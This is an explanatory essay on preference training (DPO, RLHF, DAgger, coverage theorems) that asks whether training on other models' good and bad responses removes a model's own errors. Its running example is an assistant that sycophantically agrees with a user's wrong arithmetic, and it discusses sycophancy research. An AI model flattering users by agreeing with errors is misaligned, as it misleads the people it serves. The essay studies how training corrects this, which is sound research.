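# Whether training on another model's mistakes corrects a model's own

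## How models are trained on good and bad responses, and who writes them

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, mark the better one, and adjust the model so that it favours text like the better response over text like the worse one. Often both responses were written by models other than the one being trained, because large public collections of such pairs already exist and cost little to reuse. It is an open question whether training on these pairs removes the mistakes that the model itself makes.

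Suppose a chat model tends to agree with its users, and congratulates someone who writes that 7 times 8 is 54. Its developers then train it on several thousand pairs of responses, each with a polite response from a second model marked as chosen and a rude one from a third marked as rejected. The model in training was almost never rude to begin with. The pairs may not change its tendency to agree, since no agreeing response appears among the rejected ones. They could strengthen the tendency if the model learns that pleasant responses are preferred, or weaken it if the polite answers were more accurate than the rude ones and the model generalises from that. The effect depends on what the training procedure does with a response that the model would hardly ever give.

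### From a policy to a preference loss

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

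Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Researchers call this distribution over responses a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The model's habit of agreeing is the probability its policy puts on responses that agree with the user. When a user is wrong, the policy might put 60% of its probability on responses that go along with the error, and correcting the habit means moving that probability to other responses. Rude responses might have a total probability of only one in 100,000, so training can move very little probability away from them.

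Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Developers collect good responses and train the model to make each one more probable, token by token, using no bad responses. Preference training then starts from the resulting model, and developers keep a frozen copy of it, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, for comparison.

Bad responses enter training through preference pairs. Each pair comes with a prompt $x$ and has a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard recipe, in which the fine-tuned model writes both responses and human labellers pick the better one. The recipe assumes that the labellers' choices reflect a hidden reward $r(x, y)$, and that they prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is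 the logistic function. This is the Bradley-Terry model. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so equal rewards always give a 50% chance and a lead of 2 always gives about 88%.

A reward model $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, is a network that estimates the hidden reward. Developers fit it to the pairs by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$, so that it scores chosen responses above rejected ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the policy against those scores:

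$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average score of responses $y$ that the policy produces on prompts $x$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The second is the KL penalty. KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The positive number $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on responses close to those it was fitted to, and without a penalty the policy can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

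In RLHF, the agreeable model would produce its congratulations during training and receive a score for them, but that score might not be low. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* that the reward model is trained on one set of responses and then scores another, which keeps shifting as the policy changes. A reward model trained to prefer polite responses over rude ones might give "Well done, 54 is right!" a very high score.

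Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops both the separate reward model and the sampling. It starts from a known result: for any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it sums over every possible response. But solving the equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ yields a loss that the policy can minimise directly on the pairs. Let $\rho_w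 = \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$ be the factor by which training has changed the probability of the chosen response, and let $\rho_l$ be the same factor for the rejected response $y_l$. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\!\big(\beta \log \rho_w^{(i)} - \beta \log \rho_l^{(i)}\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs in the dataset, the superscript $(i)$ marks the $i$-th pair, and $\sigma$ and $\beta$ keep their meaning. The average now runs over a stored file, so the agreeable model's congratulations affect the loss only if somebody put them there.

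The loss also depends on a response's probability only relative to its probability under the reference policy. Other things equal, lowering a rejected response's probability from one in ten to one in a thousand improves the loss exactly as much as lowering another's from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-12}$. Users would notice the first change at once, but they would notice the second only through the effect of the same parameter update on other responses. Most of the dispute is about how much that side effect can achieve.

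"Direct Preference Optimization" describes a method in which the reference policy writes both responses, but says practitioners would prefer to use existing public datasets. When the model that wrote a dataset's responses is unavailable, the paper recommends fine-tuning on the chosen responses first, to bring the reference policy closer to the data.

### Three questions behind "on-policy"

Papers on this subject use "on-policy" and "off-policy" to describe who wrote a response, how probable it is under the target model (the model being trained), or when it was sampled. These often go together, but not always.

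*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, classifies training responses by their source. Responses sampled from the current model are on-policy, and all others are off-policy, including the model's own output from an earlier stage of training.

Probability makes the matter one of degree. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, keep a dataset that other models wrote but multiply the DPO loss on each pair by two weights, one per response. In the basic version the weight is

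$$w(x,y) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

with $|y|$ the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$, so it is the geometric mean of the token probabilities under the current policy. (The final version rescales the weights so that the policy's own samples all count about equally.) A pair that the target model could easily have written keeps most of its influence, whoever wrote it, and a pair in an alien style loses much of it. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, also look at probability, but of the best responses: they ask whether the reference policy already finds these likely, and tie the value of fresh sampling to the answer.

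However, a response's probability under the target model depends on its wording, and the same kind of error can be worded in many ways. For example, a rejected response from another model may flatter the user in sentences the target model would never produce, even though the target model flatters users just as often in its own words. Strictly, a model's own error is a bad response that it gives with non-negligible probability. A dataset can therefore include the right kind of error without including any response that meets this definition for the target model.

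Online and offline training differ in when the responses are written. In Guo and colleagues' online method, the current model writes two responses at every step, a second language model picks the better one, and a DPO-style update follows. They distinguish two gaps that this closes. The first exists before training starts, between the model that wrote the dataset and the model that will learn from it. The second opens during training, as the model being trained moves away from its starting point. Using samples that the target model wrote beforehand closes only the first gap.

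Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline runs that used the same loss (IPO, a close relative of DPO) and differed only in where the responses came from. They also saved every pair that an online run had generated, shuffled the pairs, and trained a fresh copy of the starting model on them. Versions of the same model had written all of those responses, but many came from a different stage of training than the copy had reached when it trained on them. Calling the dataset simply "on-policy" or "off-policy" would hide this mismatch, which the experiment tests.

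Strictly, on-policy data are responses sampled from the target model as it currently is. Many experiments are less strict. For instance, in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) sample two responses per prompt at the start of a training round and then train on that fixed set.

### Who writes each half of a pair

The target model can write both responses. In one condition of *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the target model answers each prompt several times, and a reward model marks the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest as rejected. For the agreeable model, such pairs would often contain its actual fault, provided it sometimes resists a wrong claim. If it always agreed, no pair would contrast agreement with correction.

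In some datasets, outside models write both responses. The best-known example is *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which used a pool of 17 models, including GPT-4, Bard, several sizes of LLaMA2 chat model and the much weaker Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. Four models drawn at random answered each of 63,967 prompts, giving 255,864 responses, and GPT-4 scored each response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Many DPO experiments use a version that takes the response with the best overall score as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. Cui and colleagues used a variety of models partly so that a model trained on the data could not equate quality with one family's style. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a larger pool of 30 models from 12 families, ranging from half a billion to 671 billion parameters.

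The responses in a single-model dataset may come from a different model than the one being trained. Wang and colleagues list Anthropic's HH-RLHF harmlessness data, which come mainly from one 52-billion-parameter model, as single-model data. If someone trains a different model on these data, both the good and bad responses come from outside that model.

Mixed pairs are also common. In some, an outside response is chosen and the target model's own is rejected. Wang and colleagues build these by ranking GPT-4o's answers above the target model's. Self-play fine-tuning similarly ranks human-labelled responses above the model's output from the previous iteration. The agreeable model's congratulations would be the rejected response here. But the two responses would also differ in length, tone and layout, and training can lower the loss just as well by teaching the model those differences.

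In the reverse arrangement, the model's own response is chosen and an outside response is rejected, so the model learns to prefer what it already does. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 50,000 prompts, paired each answer with one from the smaller 3-billion-parameter model in the same family, and trained the larger model to prefer its own. They treated the larger model's answer as better by default, without having a human or AI judge compare the two. The larger model's own errors therefore never appear as rejected responses, and some may well appear as chosen ones.

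Many datasets mix these arrangements. In what they call a hybrid setting, Zhou and colleagues take five answers from the target model and one from GPT-4-turbo for each prompt, and GPT-4-turbo scores all six. They then pair a high-scoring answer with any answer that scored at least one point lower, so the source of the good and bad answers varies from prompt to prompt.

### How far apart the sources are

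Who writes the responses would matter little if models wrote much alike. Sun and colleagues tested whether they do on 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts. For each prompt, they took two outside responses from the dataset and sampled two from the policy being studied, then compared each of the policy's own responses with each outside one to see which was more probable under that policy. They did this for three models (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Zephyr-7B and Phi-2), each at three points: before preference training, after a round on outside pairs, and after a round on pairs of its own responses.

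| Policy | Before preference training | After a round on outside pairs | After a round on own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 91.1% | 94.0% | 91.1% |
| Zephyr-7B | 88.8% | 89.6% | 96.5% |
| Phi-2 | 87.0% | 84.3% | 85.9% |

*Share of comparisons in which the policy's own sample was the more probable response.*

The figures range from 84.3% to 96.5%, but would be near 50% if the sources were interchangeable. A round of training on the outside pairs barely changed them, and they rose slightly for two of the three models, so the models had not started to write like the dataset.

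The comparison shows only which of two responses is more probable, not by how much. The sampling settings favoured likely tokens, which tilts the result towards the model's own text. Sun and colleagues also mention no correction for length, although longer responses tend to have a lower total probability. In up to 16% of comparisons the outside response was more probable, so a public dataset does contain some text close to what the target model would write. Still, these models would be unlikely to produce most of the text in UltraFeedback, and its rejected responses mostly contain other models' mistakes.

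Researchers disagree about whether responses written by other models can correct a model's faults. Wang and colleagues argue that, for safety, a model has to train on its own responses, including bad ones, because those are where its faults lie. Geng and colleagues argue that it matters little who wrote a pair of responses, as long as one is better than the other in some informative way, because the model can generalise from the difference. Sun and colleagues report that the answer depends on the model and its stage of training, since their three models benefited very unequally from their own samples. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that it depends on the task. Models' own responses helped most in mathematics and code, while outside responses helped most in open-ended work such as creative writing.

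## The case for training a model on its own errors

The view that a model has to train on its own errors is older than language models. It began with programs that learned to drive or play games by copying an expert and kept failing in situations the expert had never been in. A second argument comes from preference training, where an update can remove very little probability from mistakes the model almost never makes. The mathematics supports both arguments, but under assumptions that language models only partly meet.

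### Mistakes that lead away from the teacher's examples

In imitation learning, a program learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a program trained on a human player's laps to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart. The laps were mostly alike and included few examples of recovering from mistakes. Once the program drifted off the player's usual line, it reached positions it had no examples of and kept falling off the track, and training it on more laps did not help.

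Such errors can add up quickly. Suppose the program takes a wrong action with probability $\epsilon = 0.001$ in the states that the expert visits, and the task has $T = 100$ steps. The chance of at least one mistake is then about 10%. If the first mistake ruins every later step, it spoils about 50 steps on average, so the program loses about 5 steps per run. The general bound is

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

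where $J$ is the expected total cost of a run (each step costs between 0 and 1), $\pi$ is the learner and $\pi^*$ is the expert. In this example the bound allows an extra cost of 10. Doubling the length of the task would quadruple it, and in some problems the real cost does grow this way.

Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (for "Dataset Aggregation"), collects examples in the places the learner goes. It first trains a program on the expert's runs. The program then performs the task, the expert gives the action it would have taken in each state the program reached, and the program trains again on all the examples so far. This repeats for several rounds. If the final program has error rate $\epsilon$ in the states that it reaches itself, then

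$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows only linearly with $T$. With $u = 1$, the example's bound falls from 10 to 0.1. But if even the expert could not recover, $u$ could be as large as $T$, and the bound would be quadratic again.

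With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., a program trained only on expert play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. More expert play did not help with "the particular errors the learned controller makes", as Ross and colleagues put it. The program trained with DAgger also got stuck in early rounds, but it then received examples of how to get free. The gain was smaller in a handwriting task that is closer to text generation. There, a program reads a word letter by letter, using its previous guess to help identify the next letter. It reached 83.6% accuracy when the previous letter was always correct during training, and 85.5% with DAgger.

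Language models also write each token after their own earlier tokens, so their errors could compound in the same way. But Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the gap between offline and online imitation is often smaller than these bounds suggest. They studied offline imitation with log loss, which is the negative log-probability of the expert's actions and the usual loss for language models. They first assumed that the expert always acts the same way in the same state and that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. If the learner also uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do, the amount by which it falls short of the expert grows only linearly with the length of the task, and no online method can improve on that in general.

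The improvement comes from analyzing whole runs. The older analysis gave each step its own chance of error and added these chances up over the run. Foster and colleagues show that with log loss, the chance of departing from the expert anywhere in the run is of order $\log|\Pi|/n$, where $n$ is the number of expert runs and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. This expression does not include the run's length, but if every step has separate parameters, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with length and online imitation keeps its advantage.

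DAgger's bounds therefore do not show that a language model needs to train on its own errors. Those errors may still matter when the learner cannot represent its teacher, a case Foster and colleagues leave largely open. DAgger also differs from preference training because its expert supplies the right action in situations the learner itself reaches, whereas a preference pair only ranks two finished responses. The case for preference training on a model's own errors depends on how the loss uses those responses.

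### What a DPO update changes

For a single pair, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(u)$, with $u = \beta\log\rho_w - \beta\log\rho_l$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ with respect to $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference policy is frozen, so only the current policy contributes to the gradient of $u$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

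Training moves against this gradient, which increases the difference in log-probability between the chosen response and the rejected one. The weight $\sigma(-u)$ is 0.5 at the start, when the policy equals the reference, and shrinks as this difference grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause a model to degenerate.

The simplest policy is a table with one adjustable number, a logit, for each complete response. A response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit (a softmax). Raising the log-probability of response $y$ pushes its logit up by 1 and pushes every logit $j$, including $y$'s, down by $\pi(j)$. In the DPO gradient, the $\pi(j)$ terms appear twice with opposite signs and cancel, leaving a push of $+1$ on the chosen response's logit, $-1$ on the rejected one's and nothing on any other.

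Suppose the model corrects a user's mistake (C) 60% of the time and agrees with it (A) 39.9% of the time. Two responses written by other models, a polite one (D) and a rude one (B), each have a probability of 0.05%. The third column below shows the result of training on D over B until D's logit has risen by 2 and B's has fallen by 2. The fourth column shows the result of the same shift for C over A.

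| Response | Before | After training on D over B | After training on C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, the correction | 60% | 59.8% | 98.8% |
| A, the model's own error | 39.9% | 39.8% | 1.2% |
| D, outside, chosen | 0.05% | 0.37% | 0.01% |
| B, outside, rejected | 0.05% | 0.007% | 0.01% |

The loss on the training pair falls by the same amount in both cases, since $u = 4\beta$ in each.

DPO's training signal can also become very weak before the model's outputs change. For example, if $\beta = 0.1$, a chosen response might have a log-probability of $-200$ under the reference policy. If training raises this to $-150$ and leaves the rejected response's log-probability unchanged, $u$ becomes 5 and the weight drops from 0.5 to about 0.007. The pair then contributes almost nothing to training, even though the chosen response's probability is only about $10^{-65}$ and the model will still never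 produce it.

This calculation needs some care, because any long text has a tiny probability. A 200-token answer that the model has just sampled might have a log-probability of $-100$, and the weight would shrink in the same way. The chance of producing that exact text hardly matters compared with whether similar responses become more likely along with it, which does not happen in a table.

The DPO loss can fall without the chosen response becoming more likely. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) considers a very simple model that ignores word order and gives each token a fixed score. It proves that DPO moves this model's probability away from the chosen response and towards sequences built only from the tokens that most distinguish it from the rejected one. If "the answer is 56" were chosen over "the answer is 54", probability would move towards "56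 56 56 56".

### Where the probability goes

The cancellation in the table does not hold in a real language model. Once two responses diverge, their later tokens follow different text, so the upward push on one no longer offsets the side effects of the downward push on the other. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) found that a downward push by itself lowers the logit of the rejected token and raises the others in proportion to their current probability, so the most likely of them gains most. They call this the squeezing effect and show that it is worst when the rejected token was already unlikely.

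This could make the model's own error worse. If the first two figures in the example were swapped, the model would agree with the mistake 60% of the time and correct it 39.9% of the time. One large downward step that lowers B's logit by 2, with no upward push on D, would then raise the probability of the agreeing response from 60% to about 69%. The model would become more prone to its usual fault because training penalised a fault it did not have. If the model's most likely response had been correct, the same step would have helped.

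Ren and Sutherland proved the effect for logistic regression and also looked for it in language models. During DPO on a fixed dataset, every response they tracked became less likely, including the chosen ones, which is consistent with probability moving to the model's most likely outputs. They caution that the upward push and the token-by-token structure complicate the effect in practice. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) proposes weakening the downward push only once a rejected response has become very improbable, on the grounds that many rejected responses remain informative until then. If that is right, the problem comes from pushing down text that is already improbable, and an outside response could still be useful if it is fairly likely under the target model.

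### Can a model learn a response it would never give?

The arguments so far mostly concern rejected responses, but Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) extend the case to chosen ones in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*. They study models that describe images and sometimes mention things that are not there. Some developers make rejected responses by inserting such errors into correct descriptions. Yang and colleagues object that the model did not produce these errors, so training on them neither identifies the model's own hallucinations nor makes them much less likely.

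They use the KL penalty to argue that the policy can never learn a chosen response whose reference probability approaches zero. If the new policy gives that response some fixed positive probability, the KL divergence goes to infinity. They add that the gradient weight for such a pair falls towards zero after a single update, long before the model would start to produce the response.

A softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so the claim is true as a limit but not strictly. Giving 1% of the probability to the response with a log-probability of $-200$ would add $0.01 \times (\ln 0.01 + 200) \approx 1.95$ to the KL divergence, which lowers the objective by about 0.2 units of reward at $\beta = 0.1$. The formula for the optimal policy implies that the response would need a reward about 19.5 higher than the alternatives to receive that 1%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers would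 have to prefer it in all but a few cases in a billion, so "never" is a fair description for one exact wording.

The objective allows a rare kind of response to become common. Suppose the model politely corrects the user, in any wording, with a probability of one in 100,000. To reach 50%, polite corrections need a reward advantage of $0.1 \times \ln(100{,}000) \approx 1.15$, which corresponds to labellers preferring them about 76% of the time. Whether training on a few examples achieves this depends on how far the model generalises from them to other wordings.

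The claim that one update exhausts the weight is also too general, because the size of the change depends on the learning rate. But Yang and colleagues' remedy does not need the strict form of the argument. They have GPT-4V make minimal corrections to the model's own descriptions, then fine-tune the model on the corrected text to make that text likely before running DPO. They report that this reduces hallucination. The rejected responses are the model's own, but the chosen ones come partly from GPT-4V. This also avoids a weakness of pairs written entirely by the target model, in which both responses may contain the same hallucination.

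### What the coverage theorems establish

Coverage describes how well a dataset includes the responses that matter for the policy being learned. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use it to separate DPO from RLHF. Their strongest condition, global coverage, requires a constant $C$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

for every policy $\pi$, prompt and response. A policy could put all its probability on one response, so the reference policy must give every possible response a probability of at least $1/C$. For text with a log-probability of $-200$, $C$ would have to be at least $e^{200}$.

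Song and colleagues prove that DPO has no performance guarantee without this condition, even if it has learned the rewards of the responses in its data almost perfectly. Their proof uses three responses, only two of which the reference policy ever produces. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that underrates the reward of each of these two by 0.001 has about 1% of its probability left over, which can go to the third response. The DPO loss would not change, because the data contain no example of that response. But the KL penalty in the true objective would be infinite, because the reference policy gives that response zero probability.

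RLHF samples from the current policy, so any strange responses appear during training and are penalized. Song and colleagues show that when the reward model's scores are bounded by $R'$, the KL divergence of the trained policy is at most $2R'/\beta$. The ratio then only has to be bounded for policies within that distance of the reference, which is a weaker condition, although the constant can still be very large.

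The theorem gives less support to training a model on its own errors than it first appears to. In Song and colleagues' version of RLHF, the reward model learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, and nobody labels the new samples. The theorem therefore shows the value of monitoring how the policy changes, not of labelling its mistakes. They tested this with a method that runs DPO on stored pairs and uses unlabelled samples from the current model only to measure the KL penalty. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the method raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%.

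The negative half of the result is also in some doubt. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that it is unclear whether DPO would ever output the bad policy in the proof. The policy's existence rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that the failure is common.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, do assume new labels. They study a batched form of Guo and colleagues' online method, in which each updated policy writes the next batch of pairs. They measure coverage by features, which are numerical properties of responses, and ask whether the responses in a batch vary enough in the ways that matter for the target policy. Let $r_k$ be the distance between the current policy's parameters and the target's after $k$ rounds, and $C(r_k)$ the worst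 coverage of the target by any policy within that distance. With batches of $n$ pairs, leaving out constants and logarithms, the next error satisfies

$$r_{k+1}^2 \lesssim \frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

If the batch is large enough, the update brings the policy closer to the target. A closer policy has better coverage, so the next batch is more informative and the error shrinks again.

An offline learner relies on the starting policy's coverage throughout training. In the worst case, it needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs to reduce the error to $\varepsilon$, where $C$ is the initial coverage constant. The on-policy learner needs about the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ bounds the initial distance to the target. With $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these formulas give a million pairs offline and about 39,000 on-policy, though the omitted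 constants could change both numbers considerably.

This is the strongest theoretical result for the view, since the speedup in learning comes from the model's own labelled responses. However, it assumes a softmax policy over a fixed set of features, labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and batches above a threshold of roughly $C$. Below that threshold, the model may rarely produce responses that help it learn the target, and its own samples cannot supply what is missing. Kim and colleagues also note that if another model wrote the offline data, that model's coverage replaces the starting policy's in the lower bound. A well-chosen outside dataset could therefore beat the target model's first attempts. Their most efficient method converges in two rounds, drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution chosen in advance to vary the features widely.

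### When responses share parameters

In the table, training on D over B did not change A's logit because each response had its own. A language model computes all its probabilities from the same parameters, so training that separates D from B will usually change A and C as well. The case for training a model on its own errors depends on these changes being small or unhelpful.

The four-response example shows how much this matters. Suppose the model has a single adjustable parameter that raises the logit of every response that corrects the user and lowers the logit of every response that agrees. If D corrects the user and B agrees with the mistake, moving their logits by $+2$ and $-2$ does the same to C and A. The probability of A then falls from 39.9% to 1.2%, which is as good as training directly on the model's own error. Suppose instead that the parameter controls politeness, and that A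 is polite while C is blunt. The same training on D over B then raises the probability of A to 97%.

Song and colleagues simulated learning with and without shared features. They gave each of 100 responses 16 features and trained on 10,000 preference pairs drawn from the first 50 responses. The pairs did not include the best response, but DPO still made it more likely, while the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the data fell. They then removed the features, so that each response was learned separately, as in the table. The responses outside the data became more likely on average, but the data contained no information about which of them were good.

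The features in that simulation could represent the true reward exactly. Gopalan and colleagues give an example where the features cannot, and training can make the best response less likely even if the starting policy gives every response the same probability. The best, middling and worst responses have rewards of 3, 2 and 1. A single parameter $\theta$ sets their probabilities in proportion to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1, so the policy can favour the middling response only by making the best one less likely. If nearly all the pairs compare the middling response with the worst, DPO correctly learns that the middling one is better and raises $\theta$. With $\beta = 1$ and only those pairs, the probability of the best response falls from 33% to 9%, although the labels are accurate. If the starting policy had written the pairs itself, all three comparisons would have been equally common,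 and training would have made the best response more likely.

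## The case that a contrast between other models' responses is enough

Geng and colleagues argue that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when it could have written a better one itself, so the pairs need not contain the model's own errors. Their experiments support this for general ability. Later experiments on one fault, giving in to users who dispute a correct answer, show that training on other models' responses can greatly change a model's own errors, sometimes for the worse.

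### The delta learning hypothesis

Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, by whatever standard the developers care about. The delta learning hypothesis is that there are natural preference pairs, with a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ such that $\mu(x,y_w) > \mu(x,y_l)$, that can improve a model even though fine-tuning on the chosen response would not. The chosen response in such a pair is no better than what the target model already produces, so fine-tuning on it has no effect at best and may do harm. Preference training on the pair nevertheless makes the target model better than the chosen response. The "delta" is the difference in quality within the pair. The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist, so it could be true even if some pairs with a clear difference in quality do not help.

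For the first test, Geng and colleagues took UltraFeedback and removed every response from a model that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes. Fine-tuning the stronger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the remaining chosen responses cut its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same chosen responses, paired with rejected ones, raised it from 63.9 to 64.5. That gain is small, but the contrast with the rejected responses made a difference of more than eight points between the two runs.

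A second experiment replaced quality with something easy to count, the number of sections with bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 sections per response on average. Fine-tuning it on responses with three sections lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three sections to two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs in which both responses had three sections left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

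The model learned a direction and went far beyond its examples, but it had no way to learn where to stop, since no pair showed that ten sections might be worse than six. Similarly, training an agreeable model on pairs in which one response resists a wrong claim slightly more than the other might teach it to dispute correct claims as well.

Geng and colleagues also tried on-policy data when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of its 3-billion-parameter sibling. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone lowered the score to 62.7, and reversing the preference lowered it to 63.2. The model therefore improved slightly even though the responses it learned to prefer included its own mistakes. Its own responses were rejected only in the reversed run, where the preferred responses were generally worse, so the experiment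 does not show whether rejecting the model's own mistakes in favour of better responses would have helped more.

### Matching data from much stronger models

The largest experiment used Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model. For its original preference data, the developers had models with up to 72 billion parameters respond to about 271,000 prompts, then had GPT-4o score the responses. The scoring alone cost roughly $10,000. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) note in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that the pool also included on-policy responses. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but took every chosen response from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct and every rejected one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the same model, without having a judge compare them. Training on these pairs raised the average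 score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data.

However, the chosen responses were strong on some tasks. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averages 57.5, about the same as the target, and beats it on seven of the 11 benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scores 63.1 to the target's 31.2. The target gained an average of 8.1 points on those seven benchmarks and 2.6 on the four where it was already ahead, so part of the improvement may be ordinary learning from a better model. GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, gives a cleaner example of learning from a weaker one. Training on pairs from two small Llama models raised the target's score from 76.0 to 81.5, although the better of the two scored only 75.7.

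Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and had GPT-4o rate the responses on a five-point scale. Results improved as the average difference in rating between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses mattered until it reached the target's own level and made little difference beyond that. Two datasets made the target worse. One preferred the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to the 32-billion model's, and the other preferred them to the 14-billion model's. In both cases DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses. Geng and colleagues suspect this did damage because even the rejected responses were much better than the target's own.

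Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, put much more weight on the chosen response. In their experiments, varying the rejected responses made little difference, while improving the chosen ones consistently helped, even when the gap in quality stayed the same. They also consider it unreasonable to expect a model to end up much better than its chosen responses. The GSM8K result shows that it can at least end up somewhat better, and their own formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss permits this:

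$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions that the chosen and rejected responses come from, and the formula assumes that the two responses in a pair are drawn independently. If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, so the model imitates the chosen responses. In other cases the model can overshoot $\pi_w$.

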